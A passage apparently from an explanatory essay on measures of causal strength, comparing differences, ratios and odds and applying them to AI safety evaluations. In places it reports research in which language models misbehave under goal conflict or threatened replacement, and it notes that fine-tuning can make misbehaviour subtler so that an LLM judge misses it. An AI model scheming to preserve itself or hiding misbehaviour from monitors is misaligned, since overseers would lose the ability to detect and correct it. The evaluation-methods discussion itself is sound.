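| Bullets needed | Other assassin | p1 (this assassin shoots) | p0 (this assassin doesn't shoot) | Difference |
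|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | shoots | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| One | doesn't shoot | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Two | shoots | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Two | doesn't shoot | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each assassin contributes more to the hardy victim's death by the necessity criterion, because that victim would have survived if either had held fire. Each contributes more to the ordinary victim's death by the sufficiency criterion, because either could have killed that victim alone. The difference measure gives the first ranking if we assume that the other assassin shoots, as he in fact did, and the second if we assume that he doesn't. Pearl's measure, p1, is 1 in both murders as they actually happened, so it separates them only if we assume that the other assassin doesn't shoot. Much of the disagreement between the two criteria is therefore about which circumstances to hold fixed, and switching from the difference measure to p1 does not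 settle that.

The main argument for sufficiency is that measuring contribution by necessity leads to strange conclusions about blame. Suppose ten drops of a poison are lethal, and one conspirator pours nine and another pours the tenth. Both acts are necessary, yet the first conspirator seems to have contributed more. Necessity also implies that wrongdoers can reduce their contributions by recruiting others, since each additional assassin who shoots the victim makes every shot less necessary.

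Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern accept something close to that implication. They hold that a voter is less responsible for an 11–0 victory than for a 6–5 victory. A winning voter's degree of responsibility is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other votes that would have to change before this vote became decisive. It is 1 at 6–5 and 1/6 at 11–0. This measures how close a vote is to being necessary, so Halpern does not always grade causes by sufficiency, despite his name in "Pearl-Halpern measure". A defender of sufficiency can grant that the power to prevent an outcome single-handedly matters morally, but treat it as a separate ground for blame.

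Pearl's starting point for particular events combined necessity and sufficiency. Beckers (2021), in *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation*, describes it as the intuition that a cause is a necessary element of a sufficient set. That is, some set of conditions is enough for the effect but would not be enough without the cause. The poison passes this test despite the second assassin, because the poison and the king's drinking it are together enough to kill him, and the drinking alone is not. Each bullet also passes in both of Bernstein's murders. The test explains why we call all of these causes, but it doesn't give them degrees. Beckers complains that later definitions, including the prominent ones by Halpern and Pearl, left out this intuition and relied on getting intuitive answers in problem cases.

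Questions about particular events also call for different probabilities from questions about what an intervention generally does. Lu (2026), in *Two interventionist modes of counterfactual evaluation for causal strength*, argues that Pearl's probabilities of sufficiency and necessity suit questions about particular events because they take into account what actually happened. For general comparisons, Lu introduces "interventional" versions that do not condition on those facts. For example, an engineer investigating why a model leaked a particular file usually can't determine the cause from test rates such as p1 and p0 alone, because those rates describe the model's general tendency.

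The choice of circumstances matters for general tendencies too. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of episodes, and either fine-tuning or an output filter alone would eliminate the misbehaviour. A developer who uses both, and tests each by removing it while keeping the other, will find a difference of zero both times. Removing both, however, brings the rate back to 10%, so at least one is needed.

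## Why no single measure satisfies every natural condition

Examples such as the poisoned king have not settled which measure of causal strength is best, because people disagree about the right answer in each case. Philosophers therefore often start from general properties a good measure should have, called adequacy conditions, and prove which formulas have them. A representation theorem is a proof that only one measure, up to rescaling, meets a given set of conditions. The argument from Conditional Equivalence to Pearl's measure was one such proof. Anyone who dislikes the resulting measure has to reject one of the conditions, which makes the disagreement easier to locate.

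Sprenger proves similar theorems for several other conditions, assuming in each that causal strength is a function f(p1, p0) that never falls as p1 rises and never rises as p0 rises. Each condition looks reasonable on its own, but some of them contradict each other, so no measure can meet them all. Later sections discuss further conditions, including collapsibility, which concerns subgroups, and Dominik Janzing's postulates for the strength of a single arrow in a causal graph.

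### Two conditions that lead to the difference

Suppose that steering a model lowers its rate of outright lies from 8% of answers to 3%, leaves misleading omissions at 5%, and raises flattery from 2% to 4%. No answer falls into more than one of these categories. An evaluator could report the effect on lies alone, on "lies or omissions", or on "lies or flattery". Under the condition called Separability of Effects, when we add a second, mutually exclusive behaviour to the effect, the measure should stay the same if the intervention doesn't change the rate of the added behaviour, go up if it raises that rate, and go down if it lowers it.

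The difference measure meets this condition. It is −5 percentage points for lies (8% to 3%), still −5 for lies or omissions (13% to 8%), and −3 for lies or flattery (10% to 7%). The risk ratio fails the condition because it changes from 0.375 for lies to 0.615 for lies or omissions, even though steering did not affect omissions.

Sprenger's theorem is that only differences meet Separability. To see why, add a behaviour that occurs at the same rate y with and without the intervention. Both rates go up by y, and Separability requires the strength to stay the same:

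f(p1, p0) = f(p1 + y, p0 + y).

This holds for any rates that leave room for the added behaviour, so shifting both rates by the same amount never changes the value. The function therefore depends only on the gap p1 − p0, and the rest of the condition ensures that it rises with the gap. The theorem does not fix the contrast, so it covers both Suppes' measure and Eells'. If we also choose the natural scale, the effects on mutually exclusive behaviours add up. For example, −5 for lies and +2 for flattery give −3 for lies or flattery.

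Separability suits an evaluator who counts incidents and thinks each one equally bad. But an evaluator who wants to know how thoroughly steering deals with a problem might reject separability. Steering removed five of every eight lies but only five of every thirteen answers that contained a lie or an omission, so it seems to work less well against the broader problem.

Multiplicativity concerns causes that work through an intermediate step. If an intervention affects a behaviour only by way of some variable X, its strength for the behaviour should equal its strength for X times the strength of X for the behaviour. Suppose that filtering the training data cuts the chance that a model acquires some dangerous knowledge from 0.9 to 0.3. A model with the knowledge shows an undesired behaviour with probability 0.5, and a model without it does so with probability 0.1. Then

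p1 = 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.22

p0 = 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.46

and the total effect is a difference of −0.24. The difference for the link from filtering to knowledge is −0.6, and for the link from knowledge to behaviour it is 0.4. Their product is also −0.24.

Risk ratios don't combine in this way. The two links have ratios of 1/3 and 5. Their product, 1.67, would mean that filtering makes the behaviour more common, but the true ratio is 0.22/0.46, or about 0.48. No other rule for combining the two ratios would work either, because the same two ratios can occur with different total ratios. If filtering instead cut the chance of knowledge from 0.3 to 0.1, the links would still have ratios of 1/3 and 5, but the total ratio would be 0.14/0.22, or about 0.64.

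Sprenger argues for multiplication partly from simpler requirements. A chain of causes should be no stronger than its weakest link, the order of strong and weak links should not matter, and adding a perfect link should not change the chain's strength. He grants that other rules might meet these requirements, but multiplication is the simplest, and scientists already multiply regression coefficients along a chain of linear relationships. But the condition applies only if there is a single path. Suppose filtering also makes models without the knowledge less reliable, so they show the behaviour with probability 0.2 instead of 0.1. Then p1 is 0.29, the total effect is −0.17, and multiplying the original links gives the wrong answer.

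The theorem for Multiplicativity also leads to the difference, by a longer route. Let a and a′ be the probabilities of the intermediate step with and without the intervention, and b and b′ the probabilities of the behaviour with and without the intermediate step. Multiplicativity then says that

f(a, a′) × f(b, b′) = f(ab + (1 − a)b′, a′b + (1 − a′)b′).

Sprenger gets the result by choosing convenient values:

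- With a′ = b′ = 0, the equation becomes f(a, 0) × f(b, 0) = f(ab, 0).
- With a = 0 and a′ = 1, it becomes f(0, 1) × f(b, b′) = f(b′, b), so multiplying by f(0, 1) swaps the two rates. Swapping them twice restores the original order, so f(0, 1) must be 1 or −1. It can't be 1 unless f is constant, because f has its lowest value at (0, 1) and its highest at (1, 0). Swapping the rates therefore reverses the sign.
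- For a reduction from p0 to p1, set a = (p0 − p1)/p0, a′ = 0, b = 0 and b′ = p0. The right-hand side becomes f(p1, p0), and the left-hand side is f((p0 − p1)/p0, 0) × f(0, p0). By the two results above, this equals −f(p0 − p1, 0).

So f depends only on the difference between the rates, and the sign reversal extends this result to increases. The proof determines how the measure ranks causes but not its scale, because the cube of the difference also multiplies along a chain.

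### Conditions that lead to other measures

Suppose a test program marks half of all episodes at random for a later audit, and the mark does not influence the model. An intervention that lowers misbehaviour from 10% to 4% then lowers "misbehaviour in a marked episode" from 5% to 2%. The condition No Dilution for Irrelevant Effects requires the intervention to be equally strong for both effects, because the mark is irrelevant to what the intervention does. More generally, the intervention's strength should not change when we combine an effect with a second event that is independent of both the intervention and the effect.

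The risk ratio meets this condition, since it is 0.4 in both cases, while the difference shrinks from −6 points to −3. Sprenger proves that only the risk ratio and its rescalings meet it. Requiring an irrelevant event multiplies both rates by that event's probability c, so

f(p1, p0) = f(c·p1, c·p0).

We can also use this equation to scale both rates up until the larger one is 1. For a reduction, that gives f(p1, p0) = f(p1/p0, 1), which depends only on the ratio. The same step works for an increase.

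Sprenger treats this theorem as an argument against ratios. His example is a painkiller that relieves headaches but has no effect on cholesterol. The ratio for "less headache and lower cholesterol" is as high as the ratio for "less headache" alone, so doctors might prescribe the drug for cholesterol. The example is a weaker objection than it seems, because a doctor who wants to know about cholesterol can look at the ratio for cholesterol alone, which is exactly 1. The difference is smaller for the combined outcome than for headaches alone, but it is still positive, and only because the drug relieves headaches. Whether this dilution is desirable depends on why somebody combined the outcomes, as the discussion of measurement error will show.

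Causation-Prevention Symmetry requires an intervention's strength for the absence of a behaviour to be the negative of its strength for the behaviour. For instance, lowering misbehaviour by six percentage points raises good behaviour by six points. A weaker version concerns only rankings. Suppose steering cuts lying from 50% to 40% and leaking from 10% to 4%. By the risk ratio, it works better against leaking (0.4, compared with 0.8 for lying). Under the weaker version, it should then also do more for the absence of leaking than for the absence of lying. But the absence of lying rises by a factor of 1.2 and the absence of leaking by only 1.07, so the risk ratio violates even the weaker version.

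Symmetry alone doesn't single out a measure, but Sprenger proves a new theorem by combining its weak version with a No Dilution condition restricted to causes that make an effect rarer. For reductions, No Dilution leads to the risk ratio, as before. An increase in a behaviour is a reduction in its absence, so symmetry requires ranking increases by the survival ratio. Together, these conditions give the switch relative risk, which divides the change p1 − p0 by the largest change possible in that direction, which is p0 for a reduction and 1 − p0 for an increase. Sheps' advice to use one ratio for benefits and the other for harms therefore follows from two general conditions. Sprenger rejects this measure because its derivation still relies on No Dilution.

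Under the last condition, Conjunctive Closure, an intervention that has the same strength for two independent effects should also have that strength for both occurring together. Suppose that fine-tuning raises a model's chance of passing each of two independent safety checks from 81% to 90%. Its chance of passing both then rises from 65.6% to 81%. The difference grows from 9 points to about 15, and the risk ratio from 1.11 to 1.23, so neither measure meets the condition.

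The measure log p0/log p1 stays the same when we combine independent effects with the same two rates. It equals 2 for each check and for the pair, which means that the fine-tuned model is as likely to pass two such checks as the original model was to pass one. Sprenger, who adapts a 2012 result by Atkinson, writes the fraction as log p1/log p0. That version falls as p1 rises, which contradicts his general condition, so we have to invert it. The proof starts from the fact that combining k such effects turns the rates into p1ᵏ and p0ᵏ. If strength stays the same for every k, it can depend only on the ratio of the logarithms. This measure could be useful for long tasks in which a model has to avoid mistakes at every step, provided that the steps are independent.

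### A proof that two conditions conflict

The theorems imply that no measure can meet both Separability and No Dilution, since the difference and the risk ratio rank causes differently. A direct proof needs only three comparisons and shows that the conflict does not depend on continuity or any other technical assumption about f.

Suppose that fine-tuning a model raises its rate of flattery from 20% to 40%. The strength of fine-tuning for flattery is then f(0.4, 0.2). A random mark on half of the episodes gives "flattery in a marked episode" rates of 10% before fine-tuning and 20% after it. No Dilution says that the mark makes no difference:

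f(0.4, 0.2) = f(0.2, 0.1).

Now suppose that the model refuses to answer in 10% of episodes both before and after fine-tuning, and never flatters anyone while refusing. "Flattery in a marked episode, or refusal" then has rates of 20% before and 30% after. Fine-tuning did not change the rate of refusals, so Separability says that adding them leaves the strength as it was:

f(0.2, 0.1) = f(0.3, 0.2).

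Finally, suppose that the fine-tuned model gives an answer in the wrong language in another 10% of episodes, which the original model never did. Adding this behaviour raises the treated rate to 40% and leaves the baseline at 20%. Because fine-tuning made the added behaviour more common, Separability says that the strength must go up:

f(0.4, 0.2) > f(0.3, 0.2).

Together, the two equalities imply that f(0.4, 0.2) equals f(0.3, 0.2), but the inequality requires it to be greater, so no function satisfies all three. In the example, flattery has the same pair of rates as the composite event "flattery in a marked episode, or refusal, or an answer in the wrong language", yet the two conditions imply that fine-tuning is a stronger cause of the composite event than of flattery.

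We could avoid this conflict only by giving up one of the conditions or by letting strength depend on something besides p1 and p0. A measure that treated the two events differently would have to use information about how the evaluator constructed them, which seems a serious drawback even if it lets us keep both conditions.

### Which measure meets which condition

The next table shows which conditions each measure meets. Sprenger gives these results for every measure except the survival ratio and the odds ratio. The survival ratio shares a row with Cheng's and Good's measures because all three carry the same information. The entries for the odds ratio come from applying it to the examples above. "Ranking only" means that a measure meets the weak version of symmetry but not the full one.

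| Measure | Separability | Multiplicativity | No Dilution | Symmetry | Conjunctive Closure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pearl's measure | no | no | no | ranking only | no |
| Suppes' probability raise | yes | no | no | yes | no |
| Difference measure | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| Risk ratio | no | no | yes | no | no |
| Switch relative risk | no | no | reductions only | yes | no |
| Survival ratio, Cheng's and Good's measures | no | no | no | no | no |
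| Odds ratio | no | no | no | yes, as a logarithm | no |
| log p0/log p1 | no | no | no | no | yes |

The difference meets three of the five conditions, more than any other measure. This is only weak evidence in its favour, because the count depends on the choice of conditions. For example, the survival ratio fails all five but meets an unlisted mirror image of No Dilution. If we count an episode whenever the model misbehaves *or* an irrelevant random event occurs, the share of episodes not counted falls by the same factor with and without the intervention, so the survival ratio doesn't change. It is hard to say why a good measure should ignore irrelevant events joined by "and" but not those joined by "or".

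### Testing the conditions on a judge's errors

In practice, imperfect measurement creates the situations these conditions describe. Evaluators often use a language model as a judge to decide which episodes contain misbehaviour. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes the judge's reliability by its sensitivity and specificity. Here, sensitivity is the share of episodes with misbehaviour that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of clean episodes that it does not flag.

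Suppose an intervention lowers the true rate of misbehaviour from 10% to 4%, and the judge misses half of all misbehaviour at random but never flags a clean episode. The recorded event is then "the model misbehaves and the judge flags it", and the judge's flag works like the random audit mark. The flagged rates are 5% and 2%, so the risk ratio is still 0.4, but the difference has halved from −6 to −3 percentage points. Sprenger counts No Dilution against ratios, but an evaluator would want a measure to have that property here.

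If a judge instead catches all misbehaviour but also flags 5% of clean episodes, the flagged rates are 14.5% before the intervention (10% plus 5% of the remaining 90%) and 8.8% after it (4% plus 5% of 96%). The difference is −5.7 points, close to the true −6, but the risk ratio rises from 0.4 to 0.61. False flags are an added behaviour in the sense of Separability, and they barely affect the difference because their rate is nearly the same before and after the intervention (4.5% and 4.8%). The survival ratio stays at 1.067 because the judge removes the same 5% of clean episodes from both totals.

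| Judge | Flagged rates | Difference | Risk ratio | Survival ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 10% and 4% | −6 points | 0.40 | 1.067 |
| Misses half of all misbehaviour | 5% and 2% | −3 points | 0.40 | 1.032 |
| Flags 5% of clean episodes | 14.5% and 8.8% | −5.7 points | 0.61 | 1.067 |

Most judges make both kinds of error. For a true rate p, the flagged rate is then

(1 − specificity) + J·p, where J = sensitivity + specificity − 1.

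If the judge is equally reliable throughout, subtracting one flagged rate from another cancels the first term, so the observed difference is J times the true one. If the judge also does better than chance, its errors shrink every difference by the same factor and don't change their ranking.

Ratios lack this protection, especially for rare behaviours. In the earlier comparison, intervention C reduced a behaviour from 1% to 0.5% and ranked well above intervention A (50% to 40%) on the risk ratio. With a 5% false-positive rate, the observed rates for C are 5.95% and 5.48%, a ratio of 0.92. A's ratio becomes 0.82, so A now ranks above C.

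*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* uses the example of a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. With such a judge, true rates of 10% and 4% would appear as flagged rates of 36% and 32.4%, so a 60% reduction would look like a 10% reduction. Evaluators can correct for this by having people label a sample of the same outputs, estimating the judge's two error rates from that sample, and solving the equation above for p. They can then use any of the measures again, although the estimated rates carry extra uncertainty.

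None of the conditions helps if the intervention changes the judge's reliability. Suppose fine-tuning leaves misbehaviour at 10% but makes it subtler, so the judge catches 90% of it before fine-tuning and only 60% after. The flagged rate falls from 9% to 6%, and both the difference and the ratio show an improvement, although the intervention only made misbehaviour harder to detect. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) therefore advises against using one calibration sample for two models without a reason, and recommends reporting how much J differs between them. It also warns that even a small remaining bias can make the wrong model look better when the two are nearly tied.

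### From pluralism to a default measure

Sprenger claimed in the abstract of his February 2016 preprint that no single measure meets every natural constraint, but he defended the difference measure in the final article, which appeared in *The Philosophical Review* in 2018 under nearly the same title. The philosophy repository PhilArchive lists the final article with the 2016 abstract, so readers can easily cite it for a view he had abandoned.

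In the later article, Sprenger accepts that the conditions conflict, and includes a table in which the difference fails several of them, but he argues that there is still a best measure. Many philosophers are pluralists about such questions, and Sprenger notes that pluralism is perhaps the usual conclusion for related concepts, such as how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis. He instead defends what he calls a qualified monism. He argues that if causal strength means the difference that an intervention makes, Separability and Multiplicativity are worth having and No Dilution is a defect, which leaves the difference as the best measure. Other measures may still suit special purposes, but anyone who uses one has to justify it.

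Sprenger's case rests on his judgements about the conditions, because the theorems only connect conditions with measures. A reader who prefers No Dilution can use the same theorems to defend the risk ratio. The judgements are also less certain than the theorems. Separability is natural for someone who counts incidents, but less so for someone who asks how thoroughly an intervention solved a problem. Multiplicativity is convenient when an intervention works through one known step, but interventions on a language model often work through many. And a judge that misses half of all misbehaviour gives an evaluator the kind of special reason for using a ratio that Sprenger allows.

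Other arguments for the difference don't depend on these conditions. In *Three Arguments for Absolute Outcome Measures*, Sprenger and Stegenga (2017) argue that relative measures lead people to overestimate how well treatments work, and that absolute measures, such as the difference, are better for choosing between interventions. In *How to Measure Effect Sizes for Rational Decision Making*, Jäntgen finds that the argument about choosing has a gap when the treatments were tested in different trials, but she still concludes that absolute measures do at least as well as relative ones. The dispute continues in medicine, where Stegenga has defended absolute measures against criticism by Hoefer and Krauss.

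### Doubts about degrees of causation

A more radical response to the conflict is that causation doesn't come in degrees, so there is no right measure of its degree to find. Baron, Beebee and colleagues (2025) defend a version of this view in *How Much Did Each of the Authors of This Paper Causally Contribute*. They discuss causes of particular events, such as one company's bankruptcy. Many philosophers think we need degrees of causation to explain why one person deserves more blame than another for such an event.

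Baron and colleagues reply that some other quantity can always replace degrees of causation. In an example they take from Sartorio, three people, X, Y and Z, each release ten litres of toxic liquid into a lake. All of X's liquid pollutes the lake, all of Y's evaporates, and only one drop of Z's remains. We can say that X caused more pollution than Z without saying that X was "more of a cause" of it. Where the effect has no amount, as with a death, we can appeal to how negligent each person was, or how necessary each act was. Whatever feature a theory uses to define degrees of causation, we can use that feature directly.

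Baron and colleagues then argue that nothing could serve as an overall degree of causation. One author of a paper may have had the idea without which nobody would have written it, another may have put in the most hours, and a third may have written most of the words. Asking who contributed more makes sense only once we specify more of what. To argue that these separate rankings can't be combined into an overall one, they appeal to a theorem about combining voters' preferences that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1950. Arrow proved that no rule for merging rankings of three or more options can meet four conditions at once. The rule must work for any set of rankings, it must put x above y whenever every ranking does, its ranking of x and y must not depend on a third option, and it must not always follow a single ranking. A critic could drop the requirement that every pair of causes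 be comparable, but Baron and colleagues answer that assigning blame needs a complete ranking.

Their conclusion does not extend to the effect measures used for interventions. They exclude general causal claims from their argument, and they find it plausible that such claims have at least relative strengths, such as the claim that smoking is a stronger cause of heart disease than obesity in the British population. The claim that steering lowers misbehaviour more than fine-tuning does is general in the same way. An evaluator also does not need one number to assign blame. But the advice to specify "more of what" still applies. Percentage points, shares of the original misbehaviour and factors of improvement in the clean episodes are all good quantities, whether or not any of them should be called "causal strength".

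The problem of combining rankings also applies here. Three of the invented interventions from the earlier comparison lowered misbehaviour from 50% to 40% (A), from 10% to 4% (B) and from 98% to 90% (D). Suppose a developer cannot decide between the difference, the risk ratio and the odds ratio, and so combines their three rankings by vote.

| Measure | Strongest | Middle | Weakest |
|---|---|---|---|
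| Difference measure | A | D | B |
| Risk ratio | B | A | D |
| Odds ratio | D | B | A |

Two of the three measures rank A above D, two rank D above B, and two rank B above A, so a majority vote among them is cyclic and produces no winner.

Arrow's theorem doesn't strictly apply here, because all the measures depend on the same two rates and so can't produce every possible set of rankings. A developer can avoid the circle by averaging the measures' values instead of counting votes. But the average is also a function of p1 and p0, so by the proof above it must violate either Separability or No Dilution.

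## Differences, ratios and odds when the baseline rate changes

Evaluators often measure an intervention under conditions that differ from those in which developers will use it. Suppose a team finds that fine-tuning lowers misbehaviour from 20% to 10% of episodes in a test designed to provoke it. The team wants to predict how often the fine-tuned model will misbehave in ordinary use, where the original model misbehaves in 2% of episodes, and with hostile users, with whom the original misbehaves in 80%. To do this, the team has to assume that some measure of the effect stays the same when the baseline rate changes.

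Huitfeldt and colleagues call such a measure stable, and they consider stability the most important criterion for choosing one. They express each measure as an effect function, which takes a baseline rate and returns a treated rate. For the difference, the function adds a constant to the baseline. For the risk ratio, it multiplies the baseline by a constant. For the odds ratio, it converts the baseline to odds, multiplies those by a constant, and converts back to a probability. The table applies these functions to the fall from 20% to 10%.

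| Measure assumed stable | Value in the test | Predicted rate from a 2% baseline | Predicted rate from an 80% baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference measure | −10 points | −8% (impossible) | 70% |
| Risk ratio | 0.50 | 1% | 40% |
| Odds ratio | 0.44 | 0.9% | 64% |
| Survival ratio | 1.125 | −10% (impossible) | 77.5% |

The risk ratio never predicts an impossible rate for a reduction, but it can for an increase. If an intervention doubles misbehaviour from 20% to 40%, the risk ratio predicts a rate of 160% at a baseline of 80%. The odds ratio always predicts a possible rate, which is an advantage, but that rate can still be wrong. If an intervention halves misbehaviour from 20% to 10%, then at a baseline of 80% the risk ratio predicts 40% and the odds ratio predicts 64%. The team can't determine which is closer from the original test alone. They need either evidence from other baselines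 or an understanding of how the intervention works.

### The UK AI Security Institute's case for odds ratios

Järviniemi and colleagues assumed stable odds ratios in their study of what makes language models misbehave. They gave 23 models from four companies opportunities to misbehave in 11 test environments, and varied 12 features of the environments, which they call factors. Six factors are strategic, meaning that they should matter to an agent with goals of its own. Examples are whether the model's goal conflicts with the company's, whether the company plans to replace the model, and whether misbehaving would achieve anything. The other six include instructions to avoid unwanted actions, instructions about working independently, the amount of irrelevant material, and the date. For each episode, a program set every factor at random and independently of the others. The team collected 628,653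 episodes and fitted logistic regressions of the form

log(p/(1 − p)) = b + c1 + c2 + … + c12,

where p is the probability of misbehaviour, b is a starting level and each c depends on the setting of one factor. When they pooled models and environments, they gave each combination of model and environment its own b but used the same c's for all of them. The pooled regression therefore assumes that a factor multiplies the odds by the same number whether a model rarely misbehaves in an environment or nearly always does.

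The largest effects came from giving the model a goal, creating a conflict over goals, telling it not to act against people's wishes, and telling it how independently to work. Strategic and non-strategic factors explained about equal shares of the behaviour, and for most models the strategic share lay between 30% and 70%. This share showed no trend as models became more capable. There was some evidence that more capable models are more sensitive to goal conflict, though individual models varied a lot.

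The researchers had to modify their first environments to provoke any misbehaviour, so they risked circular analysis, which is selecting a test because it shows a behaviour and then using the same test to explain that behaviour. Suppose a team tries ten versions of an environment that includes a threat to replace the model, with 50 episodes each, and the true rate of misbehaviour is 5% in every version. By luck, the worst version will typically show misbehaviour in about five episodes, or 10%. If the team then removes the threat from that version and runs it again, the rate will probably fall towards 5%, and the team may conclude that the model was trying to preserve itself.

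Running the original version again would expose this mistake, but not a subtler one. The researchers may have found wording that does raise the rate, but only in combination with the threat as they phrased it. Almost any change would then lower the rate. Their checks on random configurations and models, mentioned earlier, guard against this because they favour modifications that raise the average rate. The protection was incomplete because the researchers did not sample every setting equally. Goal conflict, for example, was present in 75% of episodes, so they learned more about how a modification worked with conflict than without it. They acknowledge that this could bias the rates for the rarer settings downwards, but do not consider it a major limitation.

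They also support odds ratios by pointing out that changes from 1% to 2%, from 5% to 10%, from 33% to 50% and from 96% to 98% each roughly double the odds. They consider it desirable for a measure to count these changes as equal. That is a good reason not to use the difference to compare a rare behaviour with a common one. However, it doesn't show that an intervention that moves one model from 1% to 2% would move another from 33% to 50%, and the pooled regression assumes that it would.

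The study offers only limited evidence on that assumption. For some combinations of model and environment, the researchers ran the same configurations 30 times to estimate how well any function of the 12 factors could predict misbehaviour. On average, a logistic regression that also included environment-specific factors captured roughly half of what was predictable, and a regression with only the 12 standard factors often captured much less. The shortfall could come from effects that vary with the baseline, other interactions between factors, or errors in the estimates, one of which exceeded 100%. In one exploratory test for interactions, the researchers checked whether the usefulness of misbehaving mattered more in certain conditions and found nothing significant. They did not compare their regressions with models that hold the risk ratio or the difference constant, so the study doesn't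 show which measure is most stable.

The results for goal conflict suggest that odds ratios can vary a great deal between environments. In one environment, a user asks an AI assistant to send an urgent email opposing a purchase of computer chips, and not sending it counts as misbehaviour. Three recent Claude models almost always sent the email when there was no goal conflict, but often didn't when there was one. Many of these failures look harmless, since the models were asking the user to confirm. A baseline near zero can produce an enormous odds ratio. If the rate rose from 0.1% to 50%, for instance, the odds ratio would be 999, and applying it to an environment with a 20% baseline would give a treated rate of 99.6%. When Järviniemi and colleagues left out this environment and three others in which the misbehaviour was debatable, the effects of goal instructions and goal conflict shrank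 greatly for the more capable half of the models.

The direction of these effects was much more consistent. When the team fitted a separate regression to each of the 253 combinations of model and environment, 92% of the statistically significant effects of goal instructions or goal conflict were increases in misbehaviour. A developer could therefore predict with some confidence that a new goal conflict will make misbehaviour more common, but not by how much.

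Odds ratios are also easy to misread. The study loosely describes a doubling of the odds as a doubling of the rate of misbehaviour. This is nearly true at a baseline of 1%, but doubling the odds raises a 50% rate only to 67% and a 90% rate only to 95%. Tsubota and Beppu (2025), in *Improved Risk Ratio Approximation by Complementary Log-Log Models*, prove that the odds ratio is always further from 1 than the risk ratio unless the treatment has no effect. They report that researchers usually treat the two as interchangeable only when the outcome occurs in less than about 10% of cases, whereas models misbehaved in 21% of all episodes in the Institute's data.

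Tsubota and Beppu suggest an alternative, which they call the complementary log ratio, log(1 − p1)/log(1 − p0). Like the odds ratio, it always predicts rates between 0% and 100%, but it is always closer to the risk ratio than the odds ratio is. For the fall from 20% to 10% it equals 0.47, which predicts rates of about 1% from a 2% baseline and 53% from an 80% baseline.

The complementary log ratio also stays the same when evaluators switch from counting prompts to counting episodes, provided that lapses are independent. In the earlier example, where rates of 10% and 4% per prompt became about 88% and 56% per episode, the complementary log ratio is 0.39 for both units, while the odds ratio changes from 0.375 to about 0.17. An evaluator who expects a stable odds ratio therefore has to say whether it is stable per prompt or per episode, because in general it can't be stable for both.

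### Pooling groups with different baselines

A related problem arises when a single test set mixes prompts with different baselines. Suppose a model misbehaves on 80% of risky prompts and 20% of ordinary ones, and steering multiplies the odds of misbehavior by 0.25 in both groups. The odds on risky prompts fall from 4 to 1, so the rate falls to 50%. The odds on ordinary prompts fall from 0.25 to 0.0625, so the rate falls to 5.9%. The last row of the table shows the combined result for a test set with equal numbers of each.

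| Prompts | p0 | p1 | Difference | Risk ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | 80% | 50% | −30 points | 0.63 | 0.25 |
| Ordinary | 20% | 5.9% | −14.1 points | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| All | 50% | 27.9% | −22.1 points | 0.56 | 0.39 |

The odds ratio is 0.25 in each group but 0.39 for all the prompts together, so steering appears to work less well overall than in either group. This happens because odds are not proportional to probabilities, so the odds for an average rate differ from the average of the odds. There is no confounding, because every prompt was run both with and without steering.

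A measure is collapsible if its value for the whole population is always a weighted average of its values in the subgroups. Colnet and colleagues require the weights to be positive, add up to 1, and depend only on the sizes and baselines of the subgroups. The difference is collapsible with the group sizes as weights, so the average of −30 and −14.1 gives the overall difference of −22.1. For the risk ratio, each group's weight is its share of the original misbehaviour. Risky prompts account for 80% of it, so the overall ratio is 0.8 × 0.625 + 0.2 × 0.294 = 0.56. For the survival ratio, the weights are shares of the clean episodes. The odds ratio is not collapsible, and as the example shows, its overall value can lie outside the range of the subgroup values.

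The number needed to treat is not collapsible either, although its overall value stays between the subgroup values. In the stroke data mentioned earlier, it is 167 for patients at mild risk, 53% of the total, and 13 for the rest. Averaging these by group size gives about 95, but the correct overall number is 22.

An odds ratio therefore depends on how finely the evaluator divides the test cases. Two teams could test the same intervention on the same prompts and report 0.25 and 0.39 only because one team separated risky prompts from ordinary ones. Regressions have the same problem. Järviniemi and colleagues gave each combination of model and environment its own starting level, which removes one source of the problem. However, their main analysis left out some environment-specific features, such as how theatrical a security alert sounded, and some of these had large effects. Adding them would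 probably move the other odds ratios somewhat further from 1, even if nothing about the models changed.

Colnet and colleagues also prove a stronger result in favour of the difference. If we measure an intervention's effect as a difference, we can calculate it for the whole population from the effect in each subgroup and the subgroups' sizes, without knowing the baselines. They show that, apart from simple rescalings, the difference is the only collapsible measure with this property.

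For example, suppose that filtering the training data halves misbehaviour on coding prompts and leaves it unchanged on chat prompts, and that half the prompts are of each kind. If both baselines are 20%, the overall rate falls from 20% to 15%, a risk ratio of 0.75. If the baselines are instead 38% for coding and 2% for chat, the overall rate falls from 20% to 10.5%, a risk ratio of 0.53. The overall risk ratio differs between the two cases even though the overall baseline and the risk ratios within each group are the same. If filtering instead lowered the misbehaviour rate by ten percentage points on coding prompts and left it unchanged on chat prompts, the overall difference would be −5 points in both cases.

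The theorem has limited use for yes-or-no outcomes. A ten-point reduction is impossible if the baseline is below 10%, so Colnet and colleagues have to restrict the theorem to baselines at which the stated effects are possible. They also describe a case, Russian roulette, in which the difference must vary with the baseline. A player has a one-in-six chance of being shot, but if researchers count deaths over the following month, some players would have died of other causes anyway. With a baseline risk of b, the game adds (1 − b)/6 to the risk of death, which is about 17 points for healthy players and close to zero for people almost certain to die within the month. The survival ratio is 5/6 for everybody.

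The theorem describes how subgroup differences combine, but it does not imply that the difference will be the same in a new population. In the stroke data, the risk ratio is 0.6 both for patients at mild risk and for those at moderate risk. The treatment lowers the risk by 0.6 percentage points in the first group and 8 in the second, so applying one group's difference to the other would give a badly wrong estimate.

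Colnet and colleagues argue that the difference is still easier to carry over to a new population when researchers can adjust for subgroups. Researchers need to adjust only for features that change the size of the difference and differ in frequency between the two populations. For other measures, they generally have to adjust for every feature that affects the outcome and differs in frequency. With a yes-or-no behaviour, though, the two sets of features may be nearly the same, because a feature that changes the baseline will often also change the difference.

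### Sheps' rule and the switch model

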